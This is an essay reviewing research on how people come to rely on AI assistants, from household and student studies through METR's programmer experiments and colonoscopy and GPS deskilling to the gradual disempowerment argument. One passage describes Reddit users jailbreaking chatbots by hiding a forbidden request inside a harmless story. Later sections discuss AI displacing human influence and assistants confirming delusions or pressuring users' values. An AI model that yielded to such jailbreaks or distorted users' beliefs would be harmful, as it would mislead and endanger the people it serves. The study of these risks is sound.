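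Confidence also mattered. Lila, in the United States, repeatedly revised emails with ChatGPT because she assumed its version must be better than hers, then blamed herself for the wasted time. Teddy, a self-assured salesman, switched to a rival, DeepSeek, when ChatGPT got stuck. Isaac, in Singapore, used AI often but said it made no difference to his sense of control, which he attributed to his upbringing.

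Angela comes closest to dependence in this study. She said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT", and the chatbot had taken over that role. Without it, she might have nobody to ask about her grief. But she seems to have lost much of her support before the chatbot replaced it, so the technology can't be blamed for all of her need. The interviews cannot show whether it has since made her less likely to look for new friends.

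People in stable circumstances also use chat assistants this way. Kvietkute and Ness (2025), in *Encountering Generative AI*, interviewed 16 people aged 20 to 25 in Norway, a country with strong public services, who used ChatGPT to reflect on themselves and their decisions. The interviews revealed a tension between feeling better able to act and handing over deliberation to ChatGPT. Because Kvietkute and Ness recruited people who used ChatGPT in this way, the study shows that such use occurs in a secure society, but not how common it is there.

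Google, which sells its own chatbot, paid for the 51-person study and employed four of its nine authors. The other five worked for the consultancy Gemic. The finding that users feel empowered and forgive mistakes is convenient for Google, but the paper also reports much that is unflattering, including participants' fears of losing their abilities. It describes all 51 participants as daily users, but the total seems to include some of the friends and relatives, who did not have to be daily users. The sample was small and deliberately made up of enthusiastic adopters, and the fieldwork took place before many people were using AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision. Interviews like these also cannot establish that unstable lives cause wider use.

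### Homework, shopping and seven-day streaks

Logs give a better idea of how often people use an assistant than interviews do. For *Learning to Live with AI*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at a university in the north-eastern United States. The histories contained 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. Two researchers read 1,882 of them and drew up categories, then had an OpenAI model apply these to the rest. The model's labels agreed well with human judgement in the samples the researchers checked.

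Students used the assistant less during spring break, the summer and the winter holidays. This is a fairly clear example of incorporation, because the assistant had become part of their academic routine, though still a small part for most of them. Students averaged 45 conversations of about 13 minutes each, or roughly ten hours in all. The amounts varied so widely that a few heavy users must account for much of the total.

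Ammari and colleagues identified five patterns in how students used ChatGPT, which they call "use genres" because people develop them for themselves. Most often, students used it to get through assignments. Nearly a third of their requests for written content were multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions, often copied from course materials. Students also used it for encouragement, and to plan their study and check their understanding. The other two patterns were repairing conversations that had gone wrong and testing whether they could believe the answers.

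Mistakes did sometimes drive these students away, at least from a conversation. One student asked how many ways the letters of MISSOURI could be arranged, pointed out that ChatGPT had miscounted the letter S, got an apology and carried on happily. Another, revising for a programming exam, received more than 20 apologies in a 141-turn conversation but never got working code. The student eventually stopped asking for help and began giving ChatGPT deliberate variations to test its reliability. Ammari and colleagues suggest that how an assistant fails matters as much as whether it fails.

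They see all this as evidence that students were learning to use AI with judgement. The repairs and tests support that reading, but the copied questions could equally mean that students were avoiding the work. The logs cannot settle this because they do not record whether a student could have answered alone. The group was small and may overrepresent motivated students, and the logs end before ChatGPT's largest growth.

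An earlier paper from the same project, *From Tutor to Confidant* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025), applies the four processes directly to ChatGPT. It treats appropriation as early experiments, incorporation as use in homework and exam preparation, and conversion as dealing with university rules and other people's opinions. These extensions are reasonable, but objectification is more of a stretch, because it becomes learning how to talk to ChatGPT and building up a personal stock of prompts. The rest of the family can't see a stock of prompts as they could a tablet on the kitchen dresser, so they have less chance to object to it.

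Replika, a chatbot that its makers sell mainly as a companion, has become part of some users' household routines. *Wild dreams and small routines* (Depounti and Natale, 2025) draws on online interviews with 20 women who used it in late 2023. All opened the app at least once a day, and many talked to it in the morning and again after work. Leslie called hers on Thursdays for encouragement before grocery shopping. Melissa's proposed a mopping party when she told it she planned to mop the floor. Julie could not find paneer in a shop, so she asked Replika for a substitute and chose tofu.

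The company encouraged such habits by rewarding users for logging in seven days in a row, and two of the women described collecting the rewards as a priority. Another talked to her Replika daily but seldom completed a full week because she forgot to open the right screen, and missing the rewards did not bother her much. These rewards complicate the idea of incorporation, because the company set part of the women's timetable.

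Several of the women wondered whether their Replika had feelings, and María thought hers had a mind of its own. However, a Loughborough University press release about the research, *AI in everyday life*, quotes Depounti saying that participants were clear that the chatbot is a machine. Depounti and Natale argue that the idea that Replika might have feelings or a mind of its own helped the women domesticate it, because it made dull chores more interesting. Domestication researchers usually expect a technology to lose its strangeness as it becomes familiar, but the chatbot still seemed somewhat strange to these women.

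The women volunteered through online Replika communities, so they were probably more devoted than most users. Still, the line between companion and tool is not sharp. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), based on a survey of 204 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT and interviews with 30, found that people used both apps for company and practical help, and moved easily between the two.

### Showing it off and keeping it quiet

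Conversion normally comes after a household has the technology, but with chat assistants it sometimes came first. In *‘Grandma, tell that story about how to make napalm again’*, Heuser and Vulpius (2026) studied early users on two Reddit forums, one for ChatGPT and one for the image generator Midjourney. They found people learning together, mostly through play with no practical purpose.

The play took three forms. In jailbreaking, users tried to get round a company's restrictions on its system, for example by putting a forbidden request inside a harmless story. In role-playing, they gave the AI a character, and in "what if" games they had it imagine other worlds. People posted their results, and others copied them, improved them and posted their own. Users worked out what the technology was for partly by showing it to strangers, so conversion and appropriation happened at the same time. The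 household, central to the original theory, played little part. But people who post on such forums are unusual, and someone who first used an assistant in a search bar may never have played with it.

At work and at university, people had reasons to hide their use of chatbots, because they expected others to judge them for it. Dagmar, a lawyer in the Google study, used chatbots for translation and feared that others would think her lazy. Some of the students asked ChatGPT to paraphrase text, which Ammari and colleagues take as a sign that the students knew handing in its words directly would be a problem. Mobile phone owners, by contrast, were under pressure to use their phones once their friends expected them to be reachable.

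This could change quickly. Charmaine thought that her colleagues respected her more because AI had improved her emails. If most of them used AI for theirs too, polished emails would become normal, and anyone who wrote without help might start to look careless. She would then need AI to keep the respect she had gained. The interviews do not show that this has happened, but Ruth came to need a mobile phone in the same way.

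### When the assistant changes or disappears

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had been talking to for over a year. Many users protested online. Some said they had lost a friend, and others complained that the new model was colder or that it disrupted ways of working they had refined over months. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time after two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

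Even 0.1% of so many users would be several hundred thousand people. The figure is also a poor measure of how many would have liked to keep GPT-4o, because by then only subscribers could choose it. But these withdrawals are a better test of attachment than of practical dependence, since anyone who had used GPT-4o to draft letters could ask GPT-5 to draft the next one in the same window. Like a family whose freezer had been swapped for another make, they might dislike the replacement and have to adjust to it, but it would still do the job. Only people who valued GPT-4o for its particular manner had no ready substitute.

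Replika's users had been through something similar. Cynthia told Depounti and Natale that her Replika had suffered when the company introduced filters in February 2023, and she felt that its programming kept it from expressing itself. Shanae, who had used hers every day during the isolation of 2020, thought that updates had taken away its feelings and opinions. Both accounts show attachment to a particular version, and neither woman described a task she could no longer do. But the interviews took place months after the change and included only women who still used the app, so they left out anyone who had quit in distress or had felt better after quitting.

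An outage removes the service itself, so it should reveal more about practical dependence. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT was unavailable or unreliable for much of the day in many countries. Users in Italy lost access for about four weeks in April 2023, after the Italian data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. But ChatGPT had launched only five months earlier, and few people had had time to build many routines around it.

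Even in a long ChatGPT outage, users could open a rival assistant, as Teddy did when ChatGPT got stuck, whereas New Yorkers had no second telephone company to turn to after the 1975 telephone fire. A failure at one AI company therefore mostly tests how much people depend on that company. To learn how much they depend on assistants in general, researchers would have to ask whether they used a rival for each task, did it themselves, asked another person, waited or gave up.

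Suppose ChatGPT and its rivals all go down the evening before the Brennans' daughter has to hand in an essay. If she grumbles but writes it herself, she was relying on the assistant. If she cannot begin because she has not planned an essay on her own for two years, she has become dependent on it. Or she may finish the essay easily but go to bed upset because she usually tells the chatbot about her day. Her messages to it earlier that week might look much the same in all three cases.

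## Programmers, doctors and drivers without their tools

Someone who refuses to work without a tool may still be able to do so. Studies of programmers, doctors and drivers without their usual tools give mixed evidence of deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task. Many programmers would rather not work without AI, but nobody has shown that they have become worse at programming. Doctors in Poland found fewer growths in unaided bowel examinations after their clinics introduced AI, though a later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Drivers who had used satellite navigation most did slightly worse in some tests of spatial memory, but it is unclear whether the heavy use or the weaker memory came first.

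### The programmers who kept tasks back

METR, an American research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran its first experiment on programmers in early 2025. The 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer over a task when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but they thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second experiment to see whether newer tools had changed this. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks from their own open-source projects. The programmers described each task before METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it, then recorded how long it took. Random assignment should make the two groups of tasks about equally hard on average. If the programmers had chosen for themselves, they would have used AI where it helped most, and the times would partly have reflected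 differences between the tasks.

This time the ten returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider even these estimates from their own experiment unreliable. More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

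Random assignment cannot correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks that programmers submit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight would each take her 5 hours by hand and 4.5 with AI. The other two would each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Over all ten tasks, AI would cut her time from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50%. But if she doesn't submit the two long tasks, METR would measure a saving of only 10%, from 40 hours to 36.

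Some programmers also left tasks unfinished when they were not allowed AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they mostly abandoned the slow ones, the remaining times understate how long work took without AI. Others struggled to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR concluded that the true benefit was probably larger than its estimates, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much larger.

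*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, estimated a 6% speed-up across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected to go much faster with AI. The programmers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, which supports METR's view of the bias. But a 12% speed-up is far smaller than finishing a 20-hour job in two hours. Either programmers withheld the tasks with the largest savings, or they overestimated those savings, as they had in the first experiment.

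### What their refusal shows

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour in the first experiment to $50 in the second. If Nadia submits one of her long tasks and has to do it by hand, she works 18 extra hours, for which METR would pay her $2,700 at the old rate and $900 at the new one. If she values her spare time at $80 an hour, she would accept the first offer and refuse the second, even with the same skills and AI tools.

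Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes that programmers refused mainly because they expected more from AI. That is plausible, but everyone in the second experiment received the lower pay rate, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of those expectations from the effect of lower pay. A group on the old rate would have helped.

Programmers could have had other reasons too. One invited to return wrote, "I really like using AI!" Another compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. People who always take an Uber can usually still walk, but they remember how long it takes. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, takes the difficulty of running the experiment as a sign that AI was speeding programmers up considerably. Kwa also suggests that writing code has often become more fun, which could lead people to spend more time on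 it than the results justify.

The Next Web's news article *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) went further, reporting that METR had been unable to repeat its study and that, according to research, AI "might be making them worse". But METR did collect data from 57 programmers, and neither experiment tested whether programmers had lost skill. In the first experiment, programmers were slower while using AI, which could have been because they spent time checking and correcting its work. That slowdown doesn't show how well they would have done alone.

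METR would have needed to compare how well the same programmers worked without AI, both before and after they had used it for some time. Ten people took part in both experiments, but they chose different tasks in each, so even their completion times would be hard to compare.

Refusal can still show what people think they would lose, but not whether they would only lose a benefit or end up worse off than before the tool existed. If Nadia gives up AI and can still do the long task in 20 hours, she is as fast as she was before she used it. If it now takes her 30, using AI has made her slower at working without it, and stopping isn't enough to undo that.

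### METR's later attempts

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said that AI made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question, and that they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. The salary question is another way to measure preference, by how much pay workers would give up to avoid working without AI.

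METR regards that price as weak evidence. It used an AI model to estimate respondents' salaries from their employer and location, and some people named sums larger than their whole estimated salary. Employees also have little reason to pay for a benefit that goes mostly to their employer. For a future survey, METR suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month, so that the answers have consequences, and asking about other tools. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether 29% is unusual, since a programmer might name a similar figure for a fast computer.

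The real gains have probably grown since the second experiment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Larger gains would also make refusal more common, even if nobody lost skill.

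METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a program run faster, and METR randomly gave them either a newer AI model, Claude Fable 5, or an older one, Opus 4.6. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot avoids refusals by not asking anyone to work without AI, which programmers had objected to, so it cannot show how well anyone would manage alone.

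### Fewer growths found in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for polyps, small growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the camera's video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer, so clinics use this share to measure quality.

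*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced such software. The 19 doctors were all experienced, and after the software arrived they did some examinations with AI and some without. The researchers compared only the examinations done without AI, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other differences between the examinations, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (confidence interval 11% to 47%).

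This study comes closer to measuring deskilling than METR's experiments, because the researchers compared doctors' work without AI before and after they had become used to it. A missed adenoma also matters to the patient. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software. According to the review, the season, an existing trend or a change in the kinds of patients could explain some of the fall. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that the researchers recorded. Three months is too short to tell whether the doctors would have kept getting worse or adapted.

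### No lasting loss in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that comes closest to a replication. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had done fewer. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require waiting for a laboratory to confirm an adenoma.

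| Share of examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and did no worse afterwards than at the start. Their average detection rate was higher in the last phase than at the start, but they may not have improved. Several doctors with low detection rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination. Some doctors' rates rose, but six of the 13 had lower rates at the end than at the start.

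The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower at the end than at the start, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. So a lasting loss as large as the central Polish estimate of 31% looks unlikely for them, although a smaller one is possible. The comparison is rough because the two teams counted different things.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in timing could reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when their unaided results fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Working with the software may have changed how the Polish doctors looked at the screen, a habit that could fade after doctors stop using it. An earlier experiment found that people's eyes moved less across the image when detection software was running. If this explanation is right, the Polish doctors were paying less attention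 but had not lost the ability to recognise an adenoma.

Another explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors had never relied much on the software. It did not raise their detection rate, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who mostly ignore a tool are unlikely to lose skill because of it. The less experienced doctors did benefit from the software, but they were still learning during the trial, which ran from November 2021 to June 2025, and their improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

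Two other studies add to the doubt about the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. That study has the same weakness, because doctors may improve over three years for many reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, followed six doctors after their training and found better results among those who had learned with the software. Six doctors are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that a tool may also teach its users.

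### Drivers who noticed fewer landmarks

Doctors usually have colleagues and records that would eventually reveal a decline in their skills, but drivers have neither, and one who always follows instructions may never find out. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020), 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, estimated how many hours they had ever used satellite navigation, then explored two virtual mazes without it.

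In one maze, 12 paths led away from a central platform, with mountains, trees and pyramids in the background. The drivers saw the paths in pairs and learned which path of each pair had an object at the end. Dahmani and Bohbot then paired the paths differently. A driver who had learned that an object lay slightly to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but one who had learned to turn left on seeing the pyramids would often go wrong. Memorising turns in this way resembles following a navigation system's instructions. After the other maze, the drivers described how they had solved it and drew a map.

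Drivers with more hours of satellite navigation tended to notice fewer landmarks and draw poorer maps. The correlations were weak, at −0.26 and −0.22, where −1 would be a perfect relationship, so hours of use accounted for about 7% and 5% of the differences between people. Five of the 11 navigation measures were statistically significantly related to lifetime hours. Heavy users learned the mazes about as quickly as anyone else.

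Such a comparison cannot show which came first. Three years later Dahmani and Bohbot invited everyone back, but they had not planned this from the start and only 13 people came. Those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime tended to have declined more on some measures. The correlation was −0.52 for map drawing, with an interval from −0.79 to −0.21. For the last part of the 12-path maze it was −0.68, but the interval ran from −0.91 to −0.10, a range from very strong to negligible. With so few people, one or two unusual drivers could produce much of the result, and Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions.

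They nevertheless think that satellite navigation probably caused the decline. They reason that if bad navigators simply used it more, heavy users would have rated their own sense of direction as worse, and they did not. This argument assumes that people judge their sense of direction accurately. But in the same study, drivers who rated themselves highly did no better in one maze, and in the other they learned faster but made more mistakes in the final test. Poor navigators may not know that they are poor, so the self-ratings cannot rule out that such people simply used satellite navigation more. *How is GPS used?*, an overview of later research, also describes lack of practice as only one of the competing explanations for the link between navigation systems and weaker spatial abilities.

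The drivers also answered questions about how dependent they felt, such as whether they were anxious driving without satellite navigation. Those who felt more dependent tended to rate their sense of direction as worse, with a correlation of −0.58. Their self-rating had no such relationship with how often they used the system. The 13 who returned had increased their use across different situations over the three years, but they did not feel more dependent. If this holds for more people, asking them whether they feel dependent could miss a growing habit.

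Losing some spatial memory also matters more in some places than in others. A Montreal driver whose phone dies can read road signs or ask somebody. Dahmani and Bohbot mention Inuit travellers in northern Canada, who traditionally find their way by the wind, snowdrifts and stars. Travellers there who rely too heavily on satellite navigation may die if it fails.

### When employees say they would struggle

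Most jobs have no measure of skill like a polyp count or a maze, so researchers often ask people directly. One British survey covered 299 employees in six sectors, including health care, education and finance, whose organisations had formally introduced AI tools. Its four questions included whether they felt confident after briefly checking AI output, whether they deferred to it, and whether they found it difficult to do tasks on their own. Daily users reported the strongest signs of dependence in their answers to all four.

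People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, which suggests that the questions measured something real about how employees saw themselves. It does not show that the employees were right. METR's programmers had misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

Even an accurate answer could have several explanations. An employee who finds it hard to write a report without AI may have lost some skill. She may be writing three times as many reports as before, much as households with washing machines came to wash more than anyone could manage by hand. Or she may write as well as ever but find the old pace unbearable. The survey took place only once, so it cannot show whether she already found reports difficult before she had AI and began using it every day for that reason.

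Larger surveys have the same limits. In Henley Business School's *AI attitudes*, 42% of 2,900 full-time British workers said in 2026 that they worried about dependency on AI tools. ITPro's *Are AI tools making us less intelligent?* reports a survey by the software company GoTo in which 30% of employees felt they could not function without AI, and 39% felt that relying on it was eroding their skills. People who worry about dependency may already have noticed a loss of skill, or they may be more careful than their colleagues to avoid one.

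A single survey is more useful for finding where to look. If most employees in one department said they struggled with a particular task, their employer could ask some of them to do it without AI and compare the results with earlier work. Repeating the question every year would also help, as long as the same people answered it.

### Preference, performance and ability

The methods differ in whether they can measure preference, performance or ability. Preference is what people choose when they have an alternative. Performance is how well they do the work under particular conditions, and ability is how well they could do it if they tried.

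| Evidence | What the researchers compared | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' refusals | Willingness to work with and without AI, at a given rate of pay | Preference |
| METR's task times | The same programmers with and without AI in the same months | Performance, including the benefit of the tool |
| Polish colonoscopies | Unaided work before AI and while doctors also used it | Performance |
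| Norwegian colonoscopies | Unaided work before AI and after it was gone | Performance, and whether any loss lasts |
| Montreal mazes | Unaided tests of heavier and lighter users | Ability, in an artificial task |
| Employee surveys | People's answers at one time | What people believe about their ability |

Nadia could give a different result on each. She strongly prefers to work with AI and refuses to do a long task without it. When her AI tools fail one Monday, the task takes her 26 hours instead of the 20 it took two years ago, so her performance has fallen. But by the third such task she is back to 20. She was out of practice but has kept most of her ability. A researcher who tested her only on that Monday would think the loss was permanent.

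Nadia could also become dependent on AI without losing any ability. Suppose her employer sees that everyone now finishes such tasks in two hours and starts promising customers delivery the same afternoon. She can still do the work by hand in 20 hours, but nobody will wait that long. Testing her skills would not reveal this dependence, because it comes from how quickly other people now expect the work to be done.

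## When reliance becomes disempowerment

Nadia cannot meet her employer's new deadlines without AI, but her employer also needs her. If she dislikes how the firm treats its programmers, she can ask for changes, and leave if it refuses. She would lose most of this bargaining power if AI could do the whole job, even if she could still program as well as ever. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that most people could lose this kind of power together, over governments and culture as well as employers.

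In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more personal kind of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. In a small share of them, people seemed at risk of adopting false beliefs or handing over decisions that depended on their own values. Most of those conversations contained no strong sign of dependence on AI. Neither kind of disempowerment is simply a later stage of dependence.

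### Why institutions need people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose between companies' products, but they also have influence because institutions cannot run without them. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and officials, and a song or a belief lasts only if people repeat it. Kulveit and colleagues think that this need does more than deliberate action to keep institutions useful to people. They add that it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

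AI could reduce the need for people. Earlier machines made people more productive or took over narrow tasks such as washing clothes, and a laundress who lost her customers could look for other work. If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all mental work, employers may have little other work to offer. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a firm that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to faster competitors, and a country that does the same may fall behind its rivals.

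In the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of demand. Companies make what people want largely because people earn wages and spend them. If wages shrank, people would have less influence over what companies make, and more of the economb might serve AI operations, such as building computing centres. Wages might not give early warning, because in a simplified model in the paper they rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

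Culture depends on people to carry it, so a belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community. This has limited how much harm beliefs can do. The limit would weaken if AI systems produced most stories and arguments and passed them on to one another. People might also need AI to take part in culture at all, much as Ruth needed a phone to keep having dinner with her friends.

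Governments need people's taxes, and they need soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders. Suppose a government collects £100 billion a year, £80 billion of it from workers' wages and spending. A strike by half the workforce puts £40 billion a year at risk, so the government has to negotiate. Twenty years later, AI companies pay £90 billion and workers pay £10 billion. Workers have the same legal rights as before, but the same strike now threatens only £5 billion a year, and the government can wait for it to end. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and tend to be less accountable to their citizens because they need less from them.

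Losses in one area can cause losses in another. If people lost their wages, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes, so they would be in a weak position to resist any conditions it attached to the money. AI companies could also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

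People disempowered by AI could still be prosperous but have little say in what happens. In a more severe outcome, they would be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI systems would use these resources more profitably.

### Would anyone stay in control?

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes on the paper, points out that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital, which presumably includes the AI systems. Few people own much capital, so the critic expects wealth and power to become very concentrated. The leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would still have strong reasons to keep control, and they could ask for warnings from aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either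 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But entrepreneurs are human, so this example does not show that AI could displace every human owner. This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. It is less reassuring for the Brennans, who would have little influence whether AI systems or a few thousand shareholders made the decisions, although shareholders might be easier to tax or vote against.

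The same notes argue that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good for people, who are often selfish and incompetent. Jan Kulveit's February 2025 essay *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* argues that such an AI would probably come from a powerful company or government and represent that institution, and that weaker AI would by then have changed the institution's goals. This is a reasonable doubt about whom the AI would serve, but it does not show that people would be worse off under it.

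A slow loss of influence should also be easier to notice and correct than a sudden seizure of power. But in conversations about the risk, Kulveit found that people tend to expect some other institution to solve the problem. When told that workers will lose their economic power, they expect the state to redistribute money, and when told that the state will need its citizens less, they expect culture and democratic institutions to restrain it. Each answer is sensible on its own, but all of these institutions would come to need people less at the same time. Nor does a slow change guarantee that people will correct it. American families had decades to notice that commercial laundries were closing, and their daughters still lost the choice of using one.

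People would still have the vote, and *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, says they will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that people can keep formal authority after losing effective influence, as in the example of the strike. Evidence from oil states is mixed on how likely that is. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes its citizens' wages. Established institutions may therefore protect citizens for some time after their government comes to need them less.

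Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse. In practice people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, so a trend can split or reverse, as it did with farm telephones. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but mainly to explain why it would fail. They expect firms that resist AI to lose to firms that adopt it, and they think governments with AI surveillance could stop protests before they grew. Jedlička has a point, because Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how strong resistance would be relative to these pressures. It remains unclear whether resistance would succeed.

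Another complaint is that the argument views the present too favourably. Kulveit and colleagues call today's institutions "fairly aligned" with what people want, but a footnote claims only that they are aligned to some degree. Their examples include states that seized their citizens' property and companies that lobbied against the public interest. If governments already serve mainly the rich, most people have less influence to lose, but they also have fewer means of resisting further losses. The complaint therefore doesn't refute the mechanism, but it does suggest that the loss would be harder to measure, because researchers who used the present as a healthy baseline could miss much of the damage.

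### Why refrigerators are different

A family that depends on its refrigerator needs the appliance, electricity and shops, but employers still need the family's work and the government still needs its taxes. The gradual disempowerment argument concerns whether anyone will still need people. People can depend heavily on a technology while others need them as much as before. For dependence on AI to end in a loss of influence, four further things would have to be true.

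1. AI would have to replace what people contribute to institutions. A refrigerator replaces daily shopping and preserving food, which never gave a family much power over its government.
2. It would have to do so across most kinds of work, so that people who lost one role could not find another that institutions needed.
3. Property, votes and protest would have to be too weak to make up for the loss.
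4. People would have to lose any realistic way of getting their influence back. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the rules.

None of the household studies tested these premises, and the critics' best case is against the third. The outcome could also happen without dependence. A clerk who has never used AI would lose bargaining power if employers stopped needing clerks, so the number of people using AI assistants is a poor measure of this risk. Dependence could still make the fourth premise more likely to be true. If citizens could no longer deal with a tax office or understand a law without an AI system, they would find it hard to challenge the people who controlled that system.

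### Disempowerment within a conversation

Sharma and colleagues studied situational disempowerment, which they could look for in a transcript. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions go against those values. A conversation with an AI assistant is disempowering to the extent that it moves the person toward any of these.

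In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could wrongly tell her that the land is only scrub. It could get the facts right but pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about wildlife. Or she could know what she thinks but run short of time and send the planners a comment drafted by the assistant that says something she does not believe.

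The definition leaves out how much power she has. The planners may ignore her comment, but she is not situationally disempowered if it expresses an accurate and sincere view. Even a prisoner can be empowered under this definition. Gradual disempowerment could therefore happen with or without the situational kind. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, suggest one connection between the two. Before AI competes with people directly, people who use AI will compete with people who do not. If AI users win with work that does not reflect their own values, economic and cultural life will gradually reflect people's values less.

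Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a user values or did next. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation made harm possible. A visit to the doctor also has this potential, because the doctor controls the prescription and much of what the patient knows, but most patients come to no harm. The researchers counted harm as actual only when the conversation contained a sign of it, such as a user expressing regret about a message they had sent.

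### One in 1,300

The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, first removed those with almost no relevance to the question, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats. Anthropic's *disempowerment patterns*, the company's own account of the study, gives these approximate rates.

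| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

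Potential for distorted action was the rarest kind at the severe level but the most common at the moderate level. This may be partly because a severe rating required many delegated decisions, and a single conversation often contains only one or two.

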